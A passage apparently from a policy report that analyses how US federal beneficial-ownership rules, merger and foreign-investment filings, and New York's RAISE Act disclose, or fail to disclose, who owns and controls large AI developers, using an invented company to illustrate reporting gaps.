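The reports were never public, unlike those in Britain's register. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) limited access to authorised recipients, including federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement. State and local investigators needed a court's authorisation, and banks needed the customer's consent.

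An agency could have used the database to check who controlled an AI developer only if it fit one of these categories. California's attorney general, who must receive notice before OpenAI's Foundation consents to a change of control, could have searched it only as part of an investigation and with a court's permission.

FinCEN opened access to beneficial ownership reports in stages. It stopped processing second-stage requests in December 2024 because of lawsuits and resumed in spring 2025, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. By August 2025 it was handling requests from 22 federal agencies, but it largely stopped processing them again that December. Investigators therefore had little time to show how useful the reports could be.

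### Why OpenAI and Anthropic were exempt from the start

The original rule had 23 exemptions. Many were for organisations that another authority already supervised, such as banks and companies that file public reports with the SEC. Another exempted large operating companies. To qualify, a company had to meet all of these conditions:

- It employed more than 20 full-time staff in the United States.
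- Its federal tax return for the previous year showed more than $5 million in gross receipts or sales, not counting those from outside the country.
- It operated from a physical office in the United States.

The law's reporting requirement depended on other conditions besides the number of employees, so a company with 30 employees and $1 million in sales also had to report. The South Carolina Attorney General (2024), who opposed the law, left out those conditions in describing it as applying to businesses with 20 or fewer employees.

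OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by the end of 2024. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had headquarters in California and annual sales far above $5 million, so neither had to file. An exempt company did not have to tell FinCEN that it was claiming an exemption. Since its public offering, Anthropic would also qualify for an exemption as a company that reports to the SEC.

The exemption for large operating companies makes sense in a law about shell companies, because a business with staff, customers and an office is easy to find and investigate. But it makes the law poorly suited to supervising AI developers, since the developers that matter most are large enough to qualify.

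A young developer could still have been covered, because the test counts sales, not investment. If Thinking Machines Lab had no significant sales in the tax year before its 2025 funding round, the original rule would have required it to name Mira Murati as a beneficial owner, but not to disclose her extra board votes.

### From injunctions to the interim rule

Opponents challenged the law in several courts. In March 2024 Judge Burke, a federal judge in Alabama, ruled that the Constitution gave Congress no power to enact it. Burke called the law "congressional overreach" (Fortune, 2024). The order protected only the people and businesses that had sued.

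On December 3, 2024, four weeks before the main reporting deadline, a Texas court blocked the law nationwide in a case brought by a company called Texas Top Cop Shop. Another judge in Texas issued a similar order on January 7, 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on January 23, but the second remained in force until February 18. FinCEN then gave most companies until March 21 to report.

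On March 2, before that date, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or American companies. On March 26 it published FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule that took effect immediately, before the public could comment.

The interim rule removed all American companies from the reporting requirement, whoever owned them. Foreign companies registered in the United States still had to report, but no longer had to name their American owners. The Treasury secretary exempted American companies under a provision of the law that allows the secretary to exempt a class of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to investigators. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree to the exemption in writing.

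The original rule had covered about 32 million companies. The interim rule left about 20,000, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The interim rule's lower figure of 11,667 is the average number of companies that FinCEN expected to file their first report each year over three years. FinCEN assumed that 20,000 existing companies would file in the first year and 5,000 new ones in each of the three years, for a total of 35,000 reports.

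### The courts upheld a law that few companies had to follow

On December 16, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, reversed Burke's decision. It held that the law was, on its face, within Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. It also rejected the claim that the reporting requirement was, on its face, an unreasonable search. The ruling did not require any American company to report, because the interim rule was still in force.

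In April 2026, the small business group that had lost asked the Supreme Court to take its case (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25-1201*, 2026). Texas Top Cop Shop filed its own petition in May without waiting for its appeals court to rule. The government opposed the April petition, arguing that a new Treasury rule might leave the small business group with nothing to dispute, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*.

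On October 5, the first day of its new term, the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision standing but does not endorse it, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. The immediate obstacle to reporting by American companies is therefore the Treasury's rule rather than the Constitution.

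### The final rule and the deletion of existing reports

FinCEN's new rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), took effect on August 14, 2026. It made the interim exemptions permanent and added some smaller ones. For example, a foreign company no longer has to name an American who helped it register.

About 28,000 foreign companies remain covered, according to Fox Rothschild lawyer Aschettino in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. About 13,000 of them had filed by the end of 2025. A foreign company with only American owners must still file a report about itself, but it lists no owners.

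FinCEN also plans to delete much of what it has already collected. It will identify Americans by documents such as passports and driver's licences, and delete their records in a single batch. It will announce on its website when it has finished but does not intend to confirm individual deletions, according to KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting*. It will keep information about Americans in filings made after February 10, 2027.

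It is less clear whether FinCEN will keep its records of foreign people who own American companies. Bisanz and colleagues and Morrison Foerster both write that FinCEN will delete information about American companies as well as American individuals. The U.S. Treasury's press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, mentions only individuals whom FinCEN reasonably believes to be American. If the law firms are right, FinCEN would also delete the records of foreign backers whom a Delaware SPV reported in 2024.

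### Was the burden worth it?

The Treasury's main argument is cost. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $680 for each of 32 million companies. It expected the work to take about 90 minutes for a company with a simple ownership structure and nearly 11 hours for one with a complex structure.

Treasury officials also argued that most small businesses are legitimate and that investigators have other ways to find owners, including subpoenas and bank records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the final rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". Aschettino reports that of the 118 comment letters FinCEN received, 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 were neutral.

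The savings from narrowing the reporting requirement are easier to establish than the loss to investigators. FinCEN acknowledged in the interim rule that it had not been able to do a robust quantitative analysis of how much the reports were worth to them. It also estimated that companies had already incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024. That is roughly $9 billion, including the cost of updates. Deleting the reports cannot recover that money, but it does reduce the risk that someone will steal or misuse the personal information in them.

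The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, calculated that the interim rule would exempt more than 99% of the companies covered. After the final rule, it said the Treasury was keeping "the floodgates open" for money launderers.

Other critics pointed out that a foreign investor who doesn't want to appear in the database can easily avoid the remaining requirement by forming an American company, which is exempt whoever owns it. This objection undermines the Treasury's reasoning. The Treasury kept the requirement for foreign companies because it saw a heightened risk from foreign criminals and sanctions evaders, but they too can avoid reporting by forming a company in Delaware.

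In late October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. In Nguyen's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice, whose attorney general leads the coalition, presents the law as a tool for catching fraudsters. States are divided over the law, and in 2024, 25 states joined a brief asking an appeals court to uphold the Texas ruling against it.

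For now, the new lawsuit does not change what companies must do. If the states win, American companies might have to report again. The states have also asked the court to stop the deletion, which they argue would break federal rules on keeping records. Sidley notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting.

### What the original rule would have shown about AI developers

| Entity | Did it have to report under the original rule? | Whom would the report name? |
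|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | – |
| American SPV run by an SEC-registered or venture capital adviser | Generally no | – |
| American SPV run by someone else | Yes | Its manager and any backer with at least 25% |
| Founders' holding company with seven equal members | Yes | Whoever had substantial control |

All four are now exempt. The last two are where the narrowing lost information.

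#### An SPV that holds the developer's shares

The law exempted pooled investment vehicles (funds that combine several people's money) if a qualifying bank, broker or investment adviser ran them. The adviser had to be registered with the SEC, or be a venture capital adviser that filed certain information with it, and had to name the fund in its own SEC filing. This exemption covered many conventional venture funds, and an SPV set up by such an adviser could also use it.

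An SPV organised by someone outside those categories had to report, since it typically had no staff or sales and so could not use the large-company exemption. But the 25% ownership threshold would have kept most of its backers out of the report. If fifty people had contributed equally, each would have owned 2%, and the report would have named only the manager.

The same problem arises when SPVs invest in one another. On Larkfield's ledger, North holds 20 shares. South owns a quarter of North, and Ana owns a fifth of South. Suppose that both vehicles had to report and that neither gave Ana any say in its decisions:

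- North's report would name North's manager. Ana's indirect stake in North is only 5%.
- If one person owned all of South, that person would have 25% of North, and North would have to name them. Because Ana owns a fifth, nobody can.
- South's report would name South's manager and anyone with at least 25% of South. Ana, with 20%, falls short.
- Ben, who bought Ana's future proceeds through a forward contract, would not appear in either report.

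An investigator could have learned from the reports who managed each vehicle without having to ask, but could not have used them to find the people who stood to gain.

Reports to FinCEN would have revealed more about a vehicle with only a few backers. ProPublica could not identify the backers of HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company that had invested in SpaceX through another fund. If that company still existed in 2024 and no exemption applied, it had to report its main owners to FinCEN, and an authorised investigator could then have looked up their names.

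The reporting rules had a gap for offshore vehicles even before 2025. A company formed in the Cayman Islands had to report only if it registered to do business in a US state, and an investor generally doesn't need to register just to hold shares. If an adviser-run foreign fund did register, it had to name only the person with the greatest authority over its strategy. Since the narrowing, it names that person only if they are not American. If an American and a foreigner share control, the fund reports the foreigner.

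#### A founders' holding company

If seven founders put their votes into a company of their own, as Anthropic's did, and owned it equally, each would have 14.3% and none would meet the ownership test. The company would then have to apply the control test.

If a majority of the seven decides how to vote, each founder has one of seven votes on the company's most important decision. That could count as substantial influence under the definition, and a cautious lawyer would probably have listed all seven. But the founders might instead have appointed one of themselves as manager and argued that only the manager had substantial control.

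The ownership test would start to work only after several founders had left. The table assumes that those who remain always own equal shares.

| Members | Share of each | Does the ownership test identify them? | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3% | No | 4 |
| 6 | 16.7% | No | 4 |
| 5 | 20.0% | No | 3 |
| 4 | 25.0% | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | 33.3% | Yes | 2 |

Two founders could leave, reducing the number needed for a majority from four to three, and still nobody would meet the ownership test. But if the company had listed all seven founders under the control test, it would have had to report each departure within 30 days. The final rule removed this requirement, which would have been a useful trigger for reporting an internal shift in control.

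#### Names without holdings

A company had to report its name, address, place of formation, tax number and beneficial owners, but not its assets. Even a complete report on the founders' LLC might therefore have told FinCEN that seven people owned or controlled it, but not that it held a majority of the votes at an AI developer.

A regulator searching the database for Larkfield would not have found North, because North's report does not mention Larkfield. The regulator would first have needed Larkfield's stock ledger, which it has no general right to see, and could then have looked up each vehicle listed there.

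An update would have been just as hard to interpret. If one of the seven founders left, FinCEN would have received a new list with six names, but its records would not have shown what the company did.

### The records that banks still keep

Banks remain a separate source of ownership information. Since 2018, FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule has required them to identify the people behind most companies that open accounts. The rule uses the same 25% ownership threshold, but for control it requires only one person with significant responsibility for managing the company. A bank opening an account for the seven equal founders' company would therefore need just one name.

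In February 2026 FinCEN reduced how often banks must identify a company's owners. Previously they had to do so each time the company opened a new account. Under the relief order, as Morrison Foerster explains, a bank need only check when the company opens its first account there, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on its earlier information, or when its own risk assessment calls for a check. A company that keeps the same bank could change hands without a new check, unless the bank notices.

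The Treasury relied on these bank records as one reason for exempting American companies. Investigators can request the records, but FinCEN itself had pointed out in 2022 that the bank rule does not require any information to be collected when a company is formed. The records are also scattered among thousands of institutions. To find out who owned or controlled North, an agency would have to learn that North existed, find out where it banked and have the authority to demand the file.

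The bank rule may change again because the Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to revise it to fit the reporting rules. FinCEN has said it can return to that work now that it has finished narrowing those rules.

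## What merger and foreign-investment filings reveal

The government can still learn who is buying into a private AI developer from two federal filings. One goes to the competition authorities before certain large share purchases, whoever the buyer is. The other goes to a committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. Both describe a particular stake in a particular company, unlike a report under the Corporate Transparency Act.

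### When a share purchase needs a merger filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to certain acquisitions to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before completing the deal. Since February 17, 2026, a purchase can need a filing only if it leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's voting securities or assets. The previous figure was $126.4 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. The total includes voting shares the buyer already owned, so an investor holding $130 million in voting shares would cross the threshold by buying another $5 million.

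If the buyer will hold between $133.9 million and $535.5 million of a developer's voting shares, a filing is required only if the parties themselves are large enough, as DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* explains. Under the federal rules in Chan Robles' *16 C.F.R. Part 801*, a newly formed company that nobody controls does not count the cash it will spend on the purchase toward its size. A new SPV of this kind with nothing but its backers' money therefore has a size of roughly zero and could buy up to $535.5 million of the developer's voting shares without filing.

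Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a person controls a partnership or limited liability company if they are entitled to at least half of its profits, or at least half of its assets when it closes. A manager who casts the votes of a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and takes 20% of its profit therefore does not control it. One manager could run ten new SPVs, each with $500 million of the same developer's shares, and vote $5 billion of stock without a filing, as long as the arrangement was not a device to avoid the act.

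An investor who has filed once can also buy much more of a company before filing again. Under the exemptions in Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 802*, the investor can keep buying for five years after the first waiting period ends, and has to file again only on reaching a higher threshold. The rules set three dollar thresholds, the highest about $1.3 billion in 2026, followed by thresholds at 25% and 50% of the voting securities.

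OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in August 2026. An investor that files for $2 billion of voting shares in a developer with that valuation owns about 0.2% of the company and has already passed the highest dollar threshold. It could then build its stake to just under 25% without another filing.

### Non-voting shares and passive investors

Voting securities entitle their holder to vote for directors, either now or after conversion. If they carry no vote yet, an investor can buy any amount without a merger filing, but may have to file before converting them. Amazon and Google could therefore invest billions of dollars in non-voting Anthropic shares without filing for those shares.

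OpenAI's shares are harder to classify because it is unclear whether anyone but the OpenAI Foundation can vote to elect directors. If the other shareholders can only remove directors, their shares may not be voting securities, and an investor could buy any number of them without filing.

The act also exempts a buyer who will hold 10% or less of the voting securities and is buying solely as an investment, with no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. No dollar limit applies, so a passive investor could own up to $85 billion of voting shares in an $852 billion developer without filing. Nvidia's planned investment in Thinking Machines Lab would give it roughly 6% of the company. If the shares carry votes, the need for a filing could depend on whether Nvidia intends to take part in the company's basic business decisions.

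An investor does not have to file just because its intentions change after a purchase. In an example from the rules, an investor buys 6% of a company passively and later decides to take part in its management. The only consequence is that it can't use the exemption for its next purchase. An investor that passively bought 9% of an AI developer could therefore start pressing its managers about model releases without notifying the agencies, as long as it bought no more shares.

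### Counting votes by board seats

When different classes of stock elect different directors, the rules weight each class by its share of the board. The formula, in section 801.12, is:

share of voting securities = (votes held ÷ all votes in the class) × (directors the class elects ÷ all directors)

An investor with several classes adds up the results. FTC staff treat classes that vote together for the same directors as one class.

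Suppose a company has seven directors, as Anthropic did before its public offering. A trust elects four of them. A founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes for the other three, and ordinary shareholders hold the rest.

| Holder | Share of votes in its class | Directors that class elects | Share of voting securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 100% | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| Founders' share | 50.1% | 3 of 7 | 21.5% |
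| Ordinary shareholders, together | 49.9% | 3 of 7 | 21.4% |

Under the act, a person controls a corporation by holding at least 50% of its voting securities or having a contractual power to designate at least half of its directors. The trust meets this test. The holder of the founders' share falls well short of it, although that holder can choose three directors and decide other matters put to a general vote, such as a merger.

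Whether a filing is required also depends on the value of the shares. At Anthropic, neither the trust's share nor the founders' share carries any claim on profits. It is debatable whether voting rights alone would be worth more than $133.9 million, even at one of the world's most valuable companies.

An outside investor's share of the voting securities would be much smaller than its economic stake. A single buyer of Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic would have about 8.5% of the general votes. Because those votes elect three of the seven directors, the buyer would hold 3.6% of the voting securities. A passive buyer would not have to file.

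The formula can also raise an investor's percentage. FTC staff told one company to treat an investor as holding 55.56% of its voting securities, not 46.18%, because the investor held all of a class that elected five of nine directors.

In January 2025 a lawyer asked FTC staff about an investor that already elected three directors. Buying more preferred shares would give it the right to nominate a fourth, subject to review by a board committee and a vote of the common shareholders. The lawyer argued that the purchase needed no filing because nominating a director was not the same as voting for one. The staff disagreed, because the investor would still be voting its shares and the later steps did not cancel that right. Such informal opinions do not bind the Commission, but they make it harder for investors to avoid disclosing a board seat by adding approval steps.

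The formula does not account for directors who have more than one vote. Under Mira Murati's reported terms at Thinking Machines Lab, one director on a five-member board would cast five of the nine votes. A class of stock that elected only that director would count as 20% of the voting securities.

### The expanded form that a court struck down

For about thirteen months, companies that had to file a merger notice had to provide much more information. The FTC's expanded form took effect on February 10, 2025, and required new written explanations and more documents, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*. It also required more information about minority holders, which could have helped the agencies see who was backing a fund.

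The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued in January 2025 over the FTC's revised premerger notification form, which by the agency's own account more than tripled the time and expense of filing. On February 12, 2026, Judge Kernodle of a federal court in Texas struck down the form. Kernodle found that the FTC had not shown it to be "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether an acquisition was unlawful, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

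The FTC appealed and asked for the ruling to be delayed. It argued that Kernodle had set the wrong standard by requiring evidence of an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). On March 19 an appeals court refused the delay. The old form now applies while the appeal proceeds, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update Fifth Circuit Action Reinstates Prior HSR Rules and Form*.

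Reinstating the form would help only with deals that already require a filing. The FTC would also still have to show that its questions are useful in competition cases. A question that would help another regulator track who controls an AI developer might not meet that standard.

### What the public learned about Musk's companies

The public sees very little of a merger filing. If the agencies end the waiting period early, they must publish a notice that names the parties, but no such notice appears if the period runs out.

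The FTC's March 2026 list, *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026), has six entries that name Elon Musk. The buyers include Tesla, Valor Equity Partners VI, DFJ Growth V and Gigafund 0.25. Each entry lists a date, a transaction number and the parties, but no price or percentage. SpaceX and xAI do not appear in any of the six.

Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Tesla was converting its investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX. It also described Musk as selling holdings to Tesla and the other investors, but the list does not establish that. Under the rules, the "acquired person" in a filing is whoever controls the company whose shares the buyer is getting, and that person may not be the seller. Since Tesla was exchanging one investment for another, Musk's name probably appears because he controlled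 SpaceX.

Companies reported 1,944 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. The agencies publish a notice when they end a transaction's waiting period early, but they suspended early termination from February 2021 to February 2025. FTX sold its Anthropic shares during the suspension, so the public would probably have seen no notice of the sale even if the shares had carried votes.

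### When a foreign stake comes under review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, and control depends on more than the number of board seats the investor holds. In one example from the regulations in the eCFR, a foreign company with 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and ordinary minority protections does not have control. In another, a foreign company has control because it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives, though the merger formula would not count that veto.

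CFIUS can also review smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An AI developer may qualify through its technology or its users' data. Under the committee's regulations, such an investment comes into scope, however small the percentage, if it gives the foreign investor any of these rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
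- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because CFIUS can investigate a deal after it closes and recommend that the president unwind it. A filing is generally mandatory if the deal gives the investor control or a right on the list, and the business would need US permission to export its critical technology to that investor. It is also generally mandatory if an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government is gaining at least 25% of the votes in such a business.

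A foreign investor can stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction by contractually giving up the listed rights. If a Gulf fund bought 8% of Larkfield, the invented company, it might sign a side letter promising not to take a board or observer seat, receive private technical information or take part in decisions about Larkfield's models. CFIUS would then generally have no power to review the purchase, and it would not receive the side letter.

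The promise to forgo access works only if the parties keep it. If Larkfield's engineers later briefed the fund on an unreleased model, the fund would have that access, but perhaps only the fund and Larkfield would know. CFIUS can ask about deals that nobody reported, but only once it hears of them.

### Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic

ATIC, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's government, agreed in 2024 to buy about 2.9% of Anthropic from FTX for $500 million. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, June 2026) still described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner and contrasted this with Anthropic's stated aim of keeping AI away from repressive governments.

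ATIC's purchase was worth nearly four times the current threshold for merger filings, but it would not have needed one because the shares reportedly carried no votes. It was also far below the 25% of votes at which a state-owned buyer must file with CFIUS. CFIUS could review the purchase only if ATIC received a right such as access to technical information. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it reviewed this purchase.

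A passive stake of this size gives its owner little power over a company. The stronger concern is that a developer may listen to an investor's wishes because it wants more money from that investor later. Neither filing measures this dependence.

Merger filings can also miss the combined stake of companies that the same foreign state controls. The merger rules do not treat a foreign state as an "entity", so two such companies count as separate buyers. Each could hold up to 10% of a developer's voting securities as a passive investment without filing, for a combined stake of up to 20%.

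If the five named buyers split the October 2025 sale of OpenAI shares equally, MGX, also based in Abu Dhabi, bought about $1.3 billion worth. That is almost ten times the merger filing threshold, but the stake is such a small part of OpenAI that a passive buyer would be exempt from filing even if the shares counted as voting securities.

### Changes that neither filing catches

CFIUS has no role when control moves between Americans. Suppose Larkfield is worth $10 billion, with 100 shares worth $100 million each, and everyone involved is American. The founder starts with 52.6% of the votes each time.

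| Change at Larkfield | Effect on control | Is there a merger filing? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder sells one high-vote share to a newcomer | The founder loses the majority | No, because the buyer holds only $100 million |
| Larkfield buys back all the employees' shares | The founder rises to 62.5% | No, because the founder buys nothing |
| Larkfield issues the founder a share with 200 votes | The founder rises to 76.9% | No, because a holder with at least 50% is exempt |
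| The founder gives the investment fund a proxy | The fund rises from 21.1% to 73.7% | No, because proxies do not count |
| The fund gets a veto in a side letter | The fund can block decisions | No, because a veto is not a voting security |
| The SPV's backers replace its manager | The new manager casts 10.5% of the votes | No, because the SPV still holds the shares |

In a 2005 exchange with a lawyer, an FTC staff member agreed that the agency's merger notification office would regard someone who gains a majority of a company's votes through a voting agreement as controlling the company, but that gaining the votes this way is not by itself a reportable acquisition. Someone could therefore gain what the office considers control of an AI developer without having to report it.

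Few officials can read the filings that do exist. Merger filings go to the FTC and the Justice Department, which generally may not publish them outside a legal proceeding. A separate law keeps confidential what companies tell CFIUS, although it can share information with other governments for national security purposes. The Justice Department belongs to CFIUS and also receives merger filings, but it cannot simply combine the two sets of records into a public register of owners.

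A state regulator would usually have to ask the company for a copy of its federal merger or foreign-investment filings, or for permission to see them. California's attorney general, for example, has no general right to check the notices it receives about OpenAI against either kind of filing.

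## New York's ownership disclosure rule for large AI developers

From January 1, 2027, New York will require large AI developers to file a list of their main owners. The requirement is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It applies whether or not anyone has just bought shares, whereas federal merger and foreign-investment filings each describe one purchase.

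Most of the act concerns safety. For example, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Which developers must file

The ownership rule applies to a "large frontier developer". Under the act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, such a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

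The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

The revenue test can leave out a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Thinking Machines Lab was planning to raise $5 billion in November 2026, but investment is not revenue. If its sales for the year were $500 million or less and it has no affiliates with large revenues, it will not have to file in 2027. New York would then receive no list showing Nvidia's planned stake of roughly 6%, even though it exceeds the 5% threshold for private companies.

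An earlier version of the act might have covered such a laboratory. It defined large developers by the computing they used, but legislators replaced that test with the revenue test in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is a poor indicator of whether control of a powerful model has changed, though it is easier to verify than computing, and California uses the same $500 million figure.

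### What the list contains

A developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, its addresses, three contacts and a list of owners. The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), has different ownership rules for private and public companies:

- A private developer lists everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more. It also lists those who held that much at any time in the previous five years.
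- A publicly traded developer lists only those who beneficially own 50% or more, and does not have to list former owners.

The private list will usually be short, since no more than 20 separate holders can each own 5% of a company. A developer has to give only the holders' names, not how much each owns, unless the state office that receives the statement requires it. The office can do so because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

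If Anthropic were still private, its list of former owners would probably have to include FTX, which held about 7.8% of the company before selling its shares in 2024. Anthropic would not have to name ATIC, the Abu Dhabi company that bought the largest block of those shares, because that block was only about 2.9% of Anthropic.

OpenAI is still private, so it must file the longer list. After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft roughly 27%, so both should appear unless their stakes have since fallen below 5%. The list would also show whether SoftBank, which has bought shares from both the company and its staff, has reached 5%. Purchases in OpenAI's employee share sales were too small to put a buyer on the list by themselves.

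The section is carelessly drafted in places. It uses "such owner" where it apparently means the developer. It is also unclear about which list applies to a private developer with a publicly traded parent, since such a company fits both descriptions.

### How the rule applies to Anthropic

Anthropic completed its public offering on November 20, 2026, six weeks before the act takes effect, so it appears to need only the 50% list. The table compares that list with the one it would have had to provide as a private company. The answers depend on whether an "interest" means a share of the company's value or of its votes, which the act does not specify.

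| Holder | Share of value | Share of general votes | On the 5% list if private? | On the 50% list if public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.4% | 0% | By value | No |
| Google | 13.3% | 0% | By value | No |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 6% | 0% | By value | No |
| Each founder's own shares | About 2% | About 1.4% | No | No |
| Founder LLC | 0% | 50.1% | By votes | By votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0% | 0% | No | No |

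Anthropic's public-company list would be empty if an interest means a share of value, because Founder LLC's single share has no economic value and no other holder comes close to 50%. If an interest means a share of votes, the list would include the LLC, whose voting share is only a tenth of a percentage point above 50%.

Reasonable arguments support both readings. "Interest" is a broad word, and a majority of the votes is an important stake in a company, even without a right to profits. But a percentage interest in a business often means a share of its equity, and Founder LLC has one share out of more than 13 billion. FinCEN's original reporting rule avoided this problem by counting an owner's percentage of the votes or of the equity, whichever was greater.

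The Long-Term Benefit Trust would not appear in Anthropic's disclosure under either reading of the rule, although it elects a majority of the company's directors. It would appear if New York measured voting power by the share of board seats a holder can fill, as the merger rules do.

#### Could the founders count as one owner?

No founder has enough shares to be on either list individually. But the act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The seven founders' combined shares are about 13% of the company's value, so if they are such a group, they would be on the private list. They would also be on the public list if votes count, because with Founder LLC's votes they have almost 60% of the general votes.

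The founders certainly act together when they decide how to vote Founder LLC's share. It is less clear whether they act together when voting their own shares, which each founder can vote separately. The act also doesn't specify whether a developer should list every member of a group or just the group.

New York could also look through Founder LLC and divide its votes among its members. Each founder would then have about 8.5% of the general votes, with about 7.2% through the LLC and 1.4% through their own shares. All seven would be on a private company's list, even if New York did not treat them as a group, but none would be on a public company's list.

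#### What New York loses when a developer goes public

The shorter list may be meant to avoid duplicating federal disclosure. New York officials can read Anthropic's share-offering document like anyone else.

The federal duty to report a stake above 5% applies only to voting stock. If a company bought a tenth of Anthropic in new non-voting shares, it would not have to file that report and would not appear on New York's list. Anthropic might have to report the sale, but later transfers of the shares could be harder to track.

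OpenAI's disclosure to New York would shrink in the same way if it went public. Neither Microsoft nor the Foundation held half of the equity after the restructuring, so a list of owners based on the value of their stakes could be empty. The Foundation's sole power to appoint directors would put it on the list only if New York treated that power as an interest.

### Who is the beneficial owner?

The act also does not define "beneficially own". The office can adopt regulations and decide what the disclosure form must contain, so it could define the term in either place.

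Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, is large enough to be covered. Its ledger lists North, the SPV with 20 of the 100 shares, and South owns a quarter of North. Three readings of "beneficially own" give three different answers:

- If the owner is the registered holder, Larkfield lists North.
- If the owner is whoever decides how to vote the shares, Larkfield lists North's manager.
- If the owner is whoever gains when the shares rise in value, Larkfield lists South, which has exactly 5%. It does not list Ana, who owns a fifth of South.

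Federal securities law generally treats a person who can vote or sell shares as the beneficial owner of those shares. If New York adopted that approach, it would learn who controlled North's votes but might never find out who had provided the money.

Larkfield may not know enough about North's backers to complete the list. Section 1428 puts the duty to disclose on the developer and does not require SPVs or their backers to identify themselves. A developer that knows as little about its indirect investors as SpaceX sometimes did could leave out a large holder by mistake.

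The office can fine a developer that submits false information, and the section makes no exception for honest mistakes. This gives developers a reason to ask the special purpose vehicles (SPVs) that invest in them who their main backers are. A cautious developer might refuse investment from an SPV unless its manager agreed to reveal those backers. But that would help only with future investors, because existing SPVs may have no contractual duty to answer.

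### When a developer must file again

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in its last statement changes materially.

Selling shares in a company does not transfer its models, so when control shifts among shareholders, early renewal depends on whether the reported information has changed. The law firm Davis Polk gives a change in ownership as an example of a material change. That reading is sensible when someone joins or leaves the reported list, but many changes in ownership would leave the same names on it.

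An investor that raised its stake in a private developer from 6% to 40% would be on the list before and after the purchase. Unless the office requires developers to report percentages, the developer could argue that nothing it had reported had changed.

Larkfield's list would contain the founder, the investment fund and North, assuming that no employee owns 5%. None of these events would add or remove a name:

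- The founder sells one high-vote share to a newcomer and loses the majority.
- The founder gives the fund a proxy for 100 votes.
- The fund gets a veto over new borrowing in a side letter.
- Larkfield issues the founder a new share with 200 votes.

A regulator comparing Larkfield's statements over time would see no difference. If the office required each holder's percentage of the votes, the proxy and the new share could change what Larkfield reports, but the veto would not. That requirement also wouldn't capture Mira Murati's reported extra board votes at Thinking Machines Lab, which she holds as a director rather than through her shares.

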